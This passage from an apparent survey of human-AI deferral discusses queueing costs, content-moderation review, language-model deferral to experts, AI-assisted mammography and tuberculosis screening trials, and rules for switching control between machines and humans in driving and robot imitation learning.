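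Alves and colleagues suspect that the records contained too few frauds to show which analysts miss them. The optimised method did perform better when the whole team consisted of analysts who followed the model, relied on few details or were unfair to older customers, perhaps because their errors are easier to predict. DeCCaF's team of nine also has more past decisions per person than a team of 50, which may explain part of the difference. A bank with a large team and short records may do just as well by assigning cases at random. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes switching between deferral strategies according to how uncertain the system's estimates are, because learned rules do badly when the data shift.

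### When deferred cases have to wait

A limit on reviews per batch doesn't account for how long each case waits. Suppose an average of 11 cases arrive each hour and a reviewer can clear 12. She has time for all of them, so a calculation based only on the number of review slots would set the price of her time at zero. But cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, so queues form, and she has little spare time to clear them.

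Let $a$ be the number of cases that arrive per hour, $s$ the number she can clear, $L$ the average number waiting or under review, and $W$ the mean time to an answer. A new case finds $L$ others ahead of it on average. Each takes $1/s$ hours, as does the new case itself, so $W=(L+1)/s$. Little's law, a general result about queues, states that $L=aW$. Substituting this gives

$$W=\frac{1}{s-a}.$$

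The formula holds in the long run if cases arrive independently of one another and the time already spent on a review doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The mean time to an answer is 20 minutes with 9 arrivals an hour and 60 minutes with 11, although the review itself takes only 5 minutes in both cases. The formula doesn't account for fatigue. Bursts of requests, like those from robotaxis during a power cut in San Francisco, also make the waits longer than it predicts.

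When a reviewer is busy, most of the delay from an extra deferral falls on other cases. Suppose deferred cases arrive at a rate of $a$ an hour, the reviewer can handle $s=12$ an hour, and each case spends an average of $W=1/(s-a)$ hours waiting and under review. The total time spent by all cases is then $aW=a/(s-a)$ hours per hour of operation, and raising $a$ slightly adds $s/(s-a)^2$ hours for each extra case. At 9 arrivals an hour, that is 80 minutes, of which 60 fall on other cases. At 11 it is 12 hours, of which 11 fall on other cases. If an hour's delay does as much harm as 0.01 errors, the delay from an extra deferral does as much harm as 0.013 errors at the lower rate and 0.12 at the higher one. A rule that counts only the case's own delay will therefore defer far too often when the reviewer is busy.

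### Learning only from the posts that moderators see

Content moderation has this problem on a huge scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. In the paper's model, a post arrives with a visible type, such as its format or the words it contains, and a hidden level of harm that is negative if the post is benign. The system decides whether to keep the post up for now and whether to add it to the review queue. Whenever a moderator is free, the system chooses the next post from the queue. The moderator sees the true harm and reverses the system's decision if it was wrong. Each post has a limited lifetime, after which nobody looks at it.

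The *idiosyncrasy loss* comes from posts that nobody reviews. Posts of the same type differ, so even if the system knows everything about the type, the best single decision for it is wrong for some posts. If half the posts of a type do harm of 1 per period and the other half do as much good, either decision loses an average of 0.5 per post per period, or 50 over a lifetime of 100 periods. The *delay loss* comes from posts admitted for review, which remain subject to the provisional decision until a moderator reaches them. The *classification loss* arises when the system has seen too few reviews to know whether a type is harmful on average, and so makes the wrong provisional decision for the whole type. More data can remove this loss but not the idiosyncrasy loss.

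Platforms commonly send a post to review if its estimated harm is close to zero, which can waste moderators' time. Suppose posts of one type have a harm of either 0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability. Their average harm is zero, but leaving them unreviewed loses only 0.05 per period. Posts of another type have a harm of 5 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Their average harm is 1, which makes them look less borderline, but removing them all without review loses 2 per period, so moderators should see them first.

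Lykouris and Weng propose a rule called BACID for the case where the system already knows how harm is distributed within each type. Let $r_k$ be the loss per period from leaving a post of type $k$ unreviewed, $\ell_k$ its lifetime and $Q_k$ the number of posts of that type already waiting. The system admits the post if

$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k\ge Q_k,\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}},$$

where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ the longest lifetime. The queue length serves as the price of a review, and their proof uses it in the same role that $\pi$ plays above. With two types and lifetimes of 5,000 periods, $\beta$ is 0.01. A type with $r_k=0.5$ then gets in as long as no more than 25 of its posts are waiting, and a type with $r_k=0.05$ as long as no more than 2 are. Each free moderator takes the oldest post of the type for which queue length multiplied by review speed is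 greatest.

Earlier work on learning from delayed feedback usually assumes that the policy doesn't affect the delay, as with the days between an advertisement and a purchase. Here the policy causes the delay, because admitting more posts for review lowers the idiosyncrasy loss but lengthens the queue. A longer queue delays both the correction of posts already in it and the labels the system learns from.

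The guarantee concerns *regret*, a policy's extra loss compared with a benchmark. The benchmark has the same review capacity, averaged over short windows of time, but the posts it admits for review never wait. In the worst case, average regret grows in proportion to $\ell_{\max}$ both for reviewing nothing and for sending everything to review. For example, if one post arrives per period and moderators can handle one every two periods, sending everything to review makes the queue keep growing, and eventually posts reach the end of their lifetime before anyone sees them. BACID's regret grows only with $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}$, so when lifetimes become 100 times longer, its bound rises only tenfold. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic policy whose rule stays fixed over time can improve on this rate.

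One simulation alternated between 4,000 periods with nine moderators and 1,000 periods with two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted its admissions to the current arrival rate and number of moderators. So it helps to look at the actual queue as well as the expected workload.

If the system doesn't know the distributions, it has to learn them from reviewed posts alone. A standard approach is to assume the largest loss consistent with the data, so that poorly understood types seem more worth reviewing. Lykouris and Weng give an example where this fails. Half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts stay relevant 96 times as long. The queue of text posts stays longer, so moderators keep taking text posts and, with high probability, never review a video. The system then has no evidence that videos are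 harmful and leaves them all up.

The standard approach undervalues video reviews because it counts only the benefit of correcting the post under review, which is small given a video's short lifetime. The first few reviews would also correct the decision on every later video. The remedy is a second queue, which holds one post at a time, for types whose average harm the system can't yet distinguish from zero. Moderators always review that post first. This adds terms to the regret bound that shrink towards zero over time. When there are too many types to learn about separately, another version estimates harm from features that posts share and groups posts that take about equally long to review.

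### Language models and busy experts

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) applies similar ideas to a language model that answers questions. The model generates 20 answers to each question, and the system measures confidence by the share that agree with the most common one. It then returns that answer or sends the question to an expert's queue, which holds at most eight questions. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert has a 0.35 probability of finishing a question in any given round.

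The best policy defers when the model's accuracy at that level of agreement is below

$$\tau_t(b)=1-\frac{M_t(b)}{c_e},$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $M_t(b)$ is the full cost of a deferral in round $t$ with $b$ questions waiting. This is Chow's rule with a price that depends on the queue. If the expert answered at once, the threshold would be 75%. In fact, even a question that joins an empty queue waits 1.86 extra rounds on average, which costs 0.056 and lowers the threshold to 69.4%. That is the highest it ever gets. As the queue grows, a deferral leads to more waiting, and the system has to accept answers that it would have checked at a quieter time.

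The model's accuracy is unknown at the start, and only expert review shows whether an answer was right. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions at some level of agreement, but on four of the first five that the expert reviews. A system that uses the observed 80% as its estimate stops deferring such questions, so no further reviews correct the error. An estimate that is too low leads to more reviews, which correct it. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore bases decisions on the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far.

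This caution resembles the approach that failed for videos, since both favour review when evidence is scarce. It works here partly because all questions share one small queue, so the expert can't keep passing over one kind of question while others pile up. The system also doesn't have to learn a separate decision about how to handle a whole type of question.

Saketos and colleagues measure regret against a policy that is given the model's accuracy at every level but has the same queue, which is a fairer benchmark than one without waiting. With $K$ levels and $T$ rounds, total regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT}$, so the bound on average regret per question falls roughly tenfold between 10,000 questions and a million. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. If the accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the thresholds,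 total regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

The experiments tested two small Qwen models on school mathematics, harder mathematics problems and medical exam questions, with 100,000 questions per run. On the mathematics sets, agreement among a model's answers was a useful guide to accuracy, and a system that took 70% agreement to mean 70% accuracy was competitive with KL-PBD. On the medical questions, accuracy hardly varied with agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then the larger model was right only 79% of the time. The same system had 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious variant of KL-PBD on these questions. That variant had the lowest regret for every combination of model and question set. Methods that ignored the queue generally did far worse, except when the expert answered immediately.

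The models of Saketos and colleagues and of Lykouris and Weng both assume that the reviewer is always right. If she errs on 10% of questions, the threshold should fall by ten points, as in the formula for fallible reviewers. Her errors would also enter the records the system learns from. If she tends to make the same mistakes as the language model, the records will overstate the model's accuracy, and the system will stop sending her the questions they both get wrong.

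## Deferral tested in medical screening

The best evidence on deferral outside simulations comes from disease screening. A breast screening programme takes the same few X-rays, called mammograms, of hundreds of thousands of women and records each radiologist's decision. The correct answer becomes known later, when a biopsy confirms cancer or a woman is still healthy at her next appointment. Researchers can therefore use the same records to estimate the accuracy of both the software and the radiologists.

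In Britain and Germany, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and colleagues help settle doubtful cases. If they still suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. Studies report both because fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that screening detects, so a programme that cleared everyone would be over 99% accurate if only those cancers were counted.

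### Rules learned from past readings

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a post-hoc rejector for diagnostic software that hospitals may not modify. CoDoC's only input is the software's score $z$, which is higher for more suspicious images. On its own, the software would recall every woman with a score of at least $\theta$. CoDoC learns for which scores a clinician should decide instead, using the score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome for each past case.

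Suppose 4% of women with cancer and 2% of women without it score in a narrow band just below $\theta$, where the software clears everyone. If radiologists would recall half of those with cancer and a tenth of those without, deferring these cases to them would raise sensitivity by 2 points and lower specificity by 0.2 points. When cases above $\theta$ are deferred, radiologists can clear false alarms but may also dismiss cancers.

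In general, let $f_1(z)$ and $f_0(z)$ be the densities of the score among women with and without cancer, and $\rho_1(z)$ and $\rho_0(z)$ the shares of each group that clinicians recall. If sensitivity has weight $\lambda$ and specificity $1-\lambda$, the advantage of deferring at score $z$ is

$$A(z)=\begin{cases}\lambda f_1\rho_1-(1-\lambda)f_0\rho_0 & \text{if } z<\theta,\\ (1-\lambda)f_0(1-\rho_0)-\lambda f_1(1-\rho_1) & \text{if } z\ge\theta,\end{cases}$$

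and CoDoC defers wherever $A(z)$ is positive. When the records contain few cancers, many different bands fit them equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimated densities, so that no single case moves a boundary far. This helped on an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning, but made almost no difference on a large British one.

The British test used the records of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Some of those cancers were probably invisible at the time of screening, which helps explain the low sensitivities:

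| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

Deferring to double reading cut the radiologists' work by two thirds and reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, without missing more cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction in false positives at 25%, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. They also call the version that defers to a single reader more accurate than double reading. According to the table, that version would have spared about 100 healthy women a recall but missed about 13 more cancers, which few programmes would accept.

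CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose decisions it had not been trained on. Without access to patients' ages, it also deferred more cases of women over 70, for whom the software's specificity was worse than the reader's. But it did not outperform the reader in that group.

Deferral helped less in screening for tuberculosis. In Dhaka, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a genetic test of their sputum, which served as the correct answer. The task was to decide from the X-ray who needed the sputum test, and five commercial systems each did this better than the radiologists. Deferring between a quarter and a third of cases to a radiologist still removed 5% to 15% of the false positives for three of the systems, but it did not significantly improve the two best.

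Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better rule could have helped by allowing up to ten deferral bands and training the rule on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on the two best systems. A rejector that sees only the score can't find cases worth deferring, though one that saw the X-ray might. Leaving radiologists out is a realistic option here, because *Towards Accurate Point-of-Care Tests for Tuberculosis in Children* reports that the World Health Organization conditionally recommends software as an alternative to human reading of these X-rays for people aged 15 and over.

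An earlier German study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), tested a simpler rule called decision referral. The software clears images that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and a radiologist decides the rest. This resembles Chow's rule, but the researchers chose the thresholds by the joint accuracy of software and radiologist on past cases, so the radiologist's errors affect the thresholds.

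On images from two screening sites that were new to the software, the software alone was worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. Together they reached a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, and the software correctly cleared 63% of the examinations by itself. With another pair of thresholds, the software cleared 74% of examinations, and specificity rose by 2.5 points with almost no change in sensitivity. With a third pair, it cleared 45%, and sensitivity rose by 6.1 points while specificity fell by 2.4 points.

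These sensitivities aren't comparable with the British ones, because the German data included only cancers that screening had found. The study therefore can't show what happens to cancers that both radiologists missed. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

Both studies also reuse decisions that radiologists made without the software. Radiologists who know they are receiving only the doubtful third of images may read them differently, as clinicians did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues when told that the system had deferred.

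### What happened in working clinics

Twelve German screening sites later used Vara's software in the PRAIM study. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and in the AI group at least one of them used the software. It tagged 57% of all examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an image it had rated highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to look again. Because radiologists made every decision, the study did not test deferral.

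After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The warning appeared for 2,233 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the software, often after seeing the "normal" tag. Some used it for the tagged images and switched to their old program for harder ones. Before adjustment, recalls were higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, so the finding that recalls did not rise depends on this adjustment. A placebo analysis found no sign of remaining bias. The benefit of the additional detections is also uncertain, because more than half were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, and the increase in invasive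 cancers was not statistically significant.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. However, 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found despite the tag would have been missed. Radiologists might have found more with more careful reading, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged images, compared with 30 seconds on images without a tag or warning.

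The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so radiologists' preferences could not distort the comparison. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. The trial therefore tested using AI to choose between one and two readers, with a radiologist still looking at every image.

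The trial's final results concern *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. Detection rates leave out these errors. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of that interval just meets the trial's requirement that AI not raise the rate by more than 20%, but the result doesn't establish that AI lowers it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced reading work by 44%.

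These results are good evidence that most images don't need a second reader when the first has AI support, but they don't establish that the first reader is unnecessary too. In a separate set of past examinations, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. If people had read only the examinations that scored 10, no one would have read the other 13% of screen-detected cancers.

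A study in Córdoba, Spain, went further and had no radiologist read low-risk images. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* describes the plan for radiologists to read only examinations scoring above 7. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the results for 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, the software's classification was final for about two thirds of examinations, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This is full deferral, but the rule is a fixed threshold that doesn't account for how accurate radiologists are on the cases they receive.

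The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% compared with ordinary double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 48 to 55 per 1,000, so each extra cancer detected came with about six extra false alarms. Women whose images went unread could not be recalled, so all the recalls came from the remaining third, and radiologists must have recalled about 15% of those women. They may have become more willing to recall because they knew the software had removed the easy cases, or because of the marks it put on the images. Either way, their behaviour on deferred cases can't be inferred from their old decisions. The higher detection rate also does not show how many cancers were among the unread images. Only a count of interval cancers, like MASAI's, can show that.

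In other recent trials, people still read every case. The British GEMINI study added software as an extra reader and deferred no cases. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. If they decided not to recall a woman but the software had flagged her mammogram, a panel of senior readers reviewed her images.

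*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial of Google's software at 12 British sites, where the images differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. The software did not influence care in that trial. In a clinic where nobody reads the low-risk images, a threshold that no longer suited the images could go unnoticed until the missed cancers appeared.

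### Human, machine, or human with advice

In PRAIM and MASAI, radiologists found more cancers with the software's help. This seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. In their experiment, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The average opinion of five specialists served as the correct answer, since most chest conditions have no definitive test.

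The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and its predictions did move their judgements. They improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist revises her opinion. Let $p_0$ be the probability of disease that her own information supports, and $\Lambda$ how many times more likely the AI's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Her revised probability $p$ satisfies

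$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\log\Lambda+d\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

A radiologist reasons correctly if $b=d=1$ and $\Lambda$ counts only what the AI adds to her own information. In the experiment, $b$ was smaller than $d$ (underweighting), and radiologists calculated $\Lambda$ as if the AI had not used the same X-ray they had (double counting).

Suppose a radiologist has seen a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 30%. The AI is reacting to the same shadow, so its output should leave her estimate unchanged. If she counts the shadow twice by treating the AI's output as independent evidence with $\Lambda=4$, her estimate rises to 63%. If she also gives the AI only half its weight, her estimate rises to 46%, so persuading her to trust the AI more would make her judgement worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that double counting can make AI advice harmful, but underweighting alone can't.

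Their conclusion that few cases should go to a radiologist with AI advice comes from comparing that option with the AI alone and a radiologist alone. Given the AI's prediction, the best option minimises

$$m\,V+C,$$

where $V$ is the expected harm from errors, measured in missed diagnoses, $m$ is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars, and $C$ is the cost of the radiologist's time. CoDoC makes a similar comparison without the option of an assisted radiologist, which the experiment measured directly.

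The difference from PRAIM probably has to do with when the advice appears. PRAIM showed warnings only when the software was highly confident, and only after the radiologist had formed an opinion. The experiment showed a probability for every case, including those where the AI was unsure and its advice did harm. This suggests that a system should withhold its uncertain predictions when it defers, much as Bondi and colleagues found with wildlife photographs.

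Evidence from routine use is another reason to measure how people respond to advice instead of assuming it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 389 radiologists who looked for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with the software on 97% of the scans it called negative but only 84% of those it called positive. Agreement rates don't measure who was right, but anyone who designs a deferral rule assuming that radiologists will accept every confident output, as Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation, would overestimate the effect of the positive ones.

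Medical screening barely tests how deferral works when delay is dangerous or when one decision affects the next. A mammogram doesn't change before someone reads it, and the German programme typically takes up to two weeks to complete the examination of a woman without cancer, so a queue of a day or two does little harm. Reading one woman's mammogram also has no effect on the next woman's. In traffic, however, a car keeps moving while it waits for a person to respond, and each action changes the situation in which the next one is taken.

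## Switching control between machine and human, step by step

When decisions form a sequence, comparing the machine's error rate with the human's on the current decision is not enough. If the machine steers a car into the left lane, whoever drives next has to deal with the traffic there. A narrow gap between two lorries might be manageable for software that reacts in a tenth of a second but not for a person who has just taken the wheel. Each handover also burdens the person, who has to stop what she was doing and work out what is happening on the road.

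Suppose a machine drives a car and can hand over to a human for any stretch of road. On each busy stretch, letting the machine drive costs 6, mostly in expected damage, and letting the human drive costs 2, including her time. Each switch costs 3. For a single busy stretch, switching to the human and back costs $3+2+3=8$ in total, so the machine should keep driving at a cost of 6. For two busy stretches in a row, letting the machine drive costs 12, while switching to the human and back costs $3+2+2+3=10$, so the machine should hand over.

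A rule that evaluates one stretch at a time can't get both cases right, because the human's advantage on each stretch is 4 in both. If the rule leaves out switching costs, the machine hands over control even for a single stretch. If it subtracts the full cost of 6 for switching there and back from the advantage on every stretch, the machine never hands over control.

### Three costs and a backward recursion

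Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes*, put this reasoning in general form. Their paper is a later version of *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020). A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Let $s_t$ be the state of the road at step $t$, $d_t$ the driver in control and $a_t$ the driver's action. The total cost over $L$ steps is

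$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[c_e(s_t,a_t)+c_c(d_t)+c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})\big].$$

The environment cost $c_e$ covers the consequences of the action, such as hitting something. The control cost $c_c$ applies at each step and depends on which driver is in control, so a company that wants its human drivers to do less can raise it for them. The switching cost $c_x$ applies only when control switches from one driver to another.

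Each step has two layers. In the switching layer, the system chooses a driver $d'$, who takes action $a$ with probability $p_{d'}(a\mid s)$. In the action layer, the road moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. If these probabilities are known, the system can find the best policy by working backwards from the end. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards when the state is $s$ and driver $d$ has had control until now. Then

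$$v_t(s,d)=\min_{d'}\Big[c_c(d')+c_x(d',d)+\sum_a p_{d'}(a\mid s)\Big(c_e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d')\Big)\Big].$$

In the example with two busy stretches, let the final cost be 3 if the human has control at the end, since she still has to hand back, and 0 if the machine does:

| Stretch | In control before it | Total cost if the machine drives it | Total cost if the human drives it | Best driver |
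|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Machine | 6 | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | Machine |
| Second | Human | 3 + 6 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Human |
| First | Machine | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 | Human |

On the second stretch, the best driver is whoever already has control, so the policy needs to know the previous driver as well as the state of the road. It may also keep a driver in control on a stretch where the other would have a lower cost. Suppose a quiet stretch, which costs the machine 0 and the human 1, separates the two busy ones. Letting the human drive all three stretches costs 11, compared with 12 for leaving everything to the machine and 16 for switching to the human for each busy stretch.

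### Learning how each driver behaves

In practice nobody knows these probabilities in advance. Balazadeh and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2-MC, estimates them over many episodes, such as repeated journeys. Before each episode it calculates a range of plausible values for every probability from the counts so far, with wide ranges for whatever it has rarely observed. It then solves the recursion using the most favourable values in those ranges. The resulting policy is a good one if these values are right, and if they are wrong, the episode supplies data that narrow the ranges.

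Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret relative to the best switching policy is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps. It grows roughly with the square root of that number, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The guarantee still allows high regret in early episodes. Favourable assumptions can put a driver in control because the system has little data on that driver. This is harmless in a simulator but hard to justify on a road.

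The two layers make learning faster because the effect of a left turn doesn't depend on who turned the wheel, so data from any driver improve the estimates for the road. A fleet of cars on similar roads can pool those estimates while each car learns separately about its own driver. Balazadeh and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which teams of one human and one machine avoid obstacles on a multi-lane road. UCRL2-MC did better than general-purpose algorithms that ignore the two layers.

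The human in this simulation is a program that acts on noisy estimates of each move's cost. As the theory requires, it behaves the same way whenever the road looks the same, even if it has just taken over. Balazadeh and colleagues do not address differences in reaction time or switches that the human initiates.

More recent models let the human take control herself. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), an attempt to override the machine costs mental effort $h$ and succeeds only with probability $p$. Let $V^A$ and $V^H$ be the expected future costs with the machine and the human in control. An attempt is then worthwhile if

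$$p\,(V^A-V^H)>h.$$

If human control would reduce the total loss by 4 and trying to take over adds 3, the human should try only if the chance of success is above 75%. *Flip-Team* (2026) describes the choice as a cooperative game. While the machine is in control, the best joint action may be for both sides to do nothing, for the human to take over unprompted, or for the human to take over as the machine requests it.

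### Training the machine to share control

Balazadeh and colleagues take the machine's behaviour as given. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) instead train the machine together with the rule that chooses who acts, which they call the triage policy. This is the sequential counterpart of training a classifier and a rejector jointly.

Training has two stages. The first uses records of the human driving alone, reweighted because the combined system would take different actions and so reach different states. The second trains the machine and the triage policy further while they share control with the human. This second stage is needed because switching puts an extra load on the human, who may then drive worse than in the records.

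The tests used a simulated road with three lanes and episodes of 20 steps. The penalty was 2 for driving onto grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for coming dangerously close to a car. The simulated human looked only one step ahead and mistook one kind of obstacle for clear road. When the human couldn't see cars and the machine couldn't see grass, the combined system had lower penalties than either alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the time. In another test the machine could see everything, but each step under its control added a penalty of 1, to represent a human who wants to keep driving. The machine's share of control fell to about 25%, and it mostly took over to avoid danger.

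In both tests, a machine trained to drive alone did about as well under triage as one trained to share control. Their results differed when the simulated human overlooked cars for one step after each switch. In one episode, the system with the machine trained alone handed control to the human because the machine couldn't detect a stone ahead, and the human then overlooked a car. The system trained for sharing had adapted to this lapse and left the machine in control at that point.

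With a lapse of this kind, the cost of a switch depends on where it happens. Suppose a human who has just taken over costs 7 instead of 2 on a busy stretch, but still costs 1 on a quiet stretch, where there is nothing to hit, and that switching has no other cost. The machine would cost 6 on the next busy stretch, so handing over there is worse than leaving the machine in control. Handing over one quiet stretch earlier costs only $1+2=3$ for the two stretches. The backward recursion can handle this if $c_x$ depends on the state of the road as well as on the drivers.

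Learning about a real person's lapses in this way would take far too long. With the simulated human who overlooked cars, the second stage ran for 200,000 episodes, or 4 million steps. Engineers would instead have to run a small experiment to measure how people drive after a handover, then build the result into the simulator.

### Rules for handing over a robot and taking it back

Roboticists had already studied switching as part of *imitation learning*, in which a robot learns to copy an expert. A robot trained only on recordings of the expert tends to make a small mistake, reach a situation the recordings don't cover, and then behave unpredictably. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the robot act during training while the expert supplies the correct action for every situation it reaches. This takes a lot of the expert's time, and a human driver, for example, can't steer well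 when her steering has no effect on the car.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduced the number of queries with SafeDAgger. A second network, the safety policy, predicts whether the robot's action $\pi(s)$ will be far from the expert's action $\pi^*(s)$, without asking the expert. The expert takes control when the network predicts that

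$$\lVert \pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\rVert^2>\tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ was set so that about a fifth of the initial training images counted as unsafe. The robot then trained further on the situations the safety policy marked as unsafe.

In a racing simulator, a driving network trained only on recordings drove perfectly as long as the safety policy could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of further training, the network drove perfectly by itself. But the expert was a program that had the exact positions of the other cars and could take over at once. Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict deviations one second ahead, with similar results, but they didn't test whether a second is long enough for a person to take over.

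A single threshold can also make control flip back and forth when the predicted difference hovers around it. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) made the condition for returning control to the robot stricter than the condition for calling the human. This cut the number of switches by an average of 60% on three simulated tasks, without making the robots perform worse.

The difference between two actions is also a poor measure of danger. A robot arm can take a different path from the expert's through empty space without harm, but a tiny difference matters when it grasps something. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore use separate measures of novelty and risk. To measure novelty, they train several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the data and calculate how much the copies disagree. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance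 that the robot will complete the task, with a discount for slow success. The robot calls the human if

$$\text{novelty}>\delta_h\quad\text{or}\quad\text{risk}>\beta_h,$$

and takes control back only when

$$\lVert \pi_r(s)-\pi_h(s)\rVert^2<\delta_r\quad\text{and}\quad\text{risk}<\beta_r,$$

where $\pi_r$ and $\pi_h$ are the robot's and the human's actions and $\beta_r$ is lower than $\beta_h$. When the risk is between $\beta_r$ and $\beta_h$, control tends to stay where it is, much as on the second stretch in the driving example.

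ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from a budget. If the human accepts requests on 1% of time steps, the robot requests help when novelty or risk is above the 99th percentile of the values recorded so far. It takes control back when risk is below the median, so the gap between the thresholds doesn't depend on how burdensome a switch is. Because either measure can trigger a request, the robot can exceed the budget. In one experiment with a 1% budget, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%.

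To measure the burden on the human, Hoque and colleagues count the interventions per episode, $C$, the human's actions per intervention, $I$, and the delay from switching to her and back, $L$, measured in time steps:

$$B=C\,(L+I).$$

They tested the rules on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. HG-DAgger, in the last row, leaves it to the human to decide when to intervene:

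| Method | Success without help after training | Interventions per training episode | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 0.88 | 43.6 |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 1.49 | 20.3 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best robot but required the most human actions during training. On these figures, its burden on the human is lower than SafeDAgger's only if switching to the human and back takes more than about 8 time steps, and lower than LazyDAgger's only if it takes more than about 52. Its greater success may be partly due to having more human actions to learn from.

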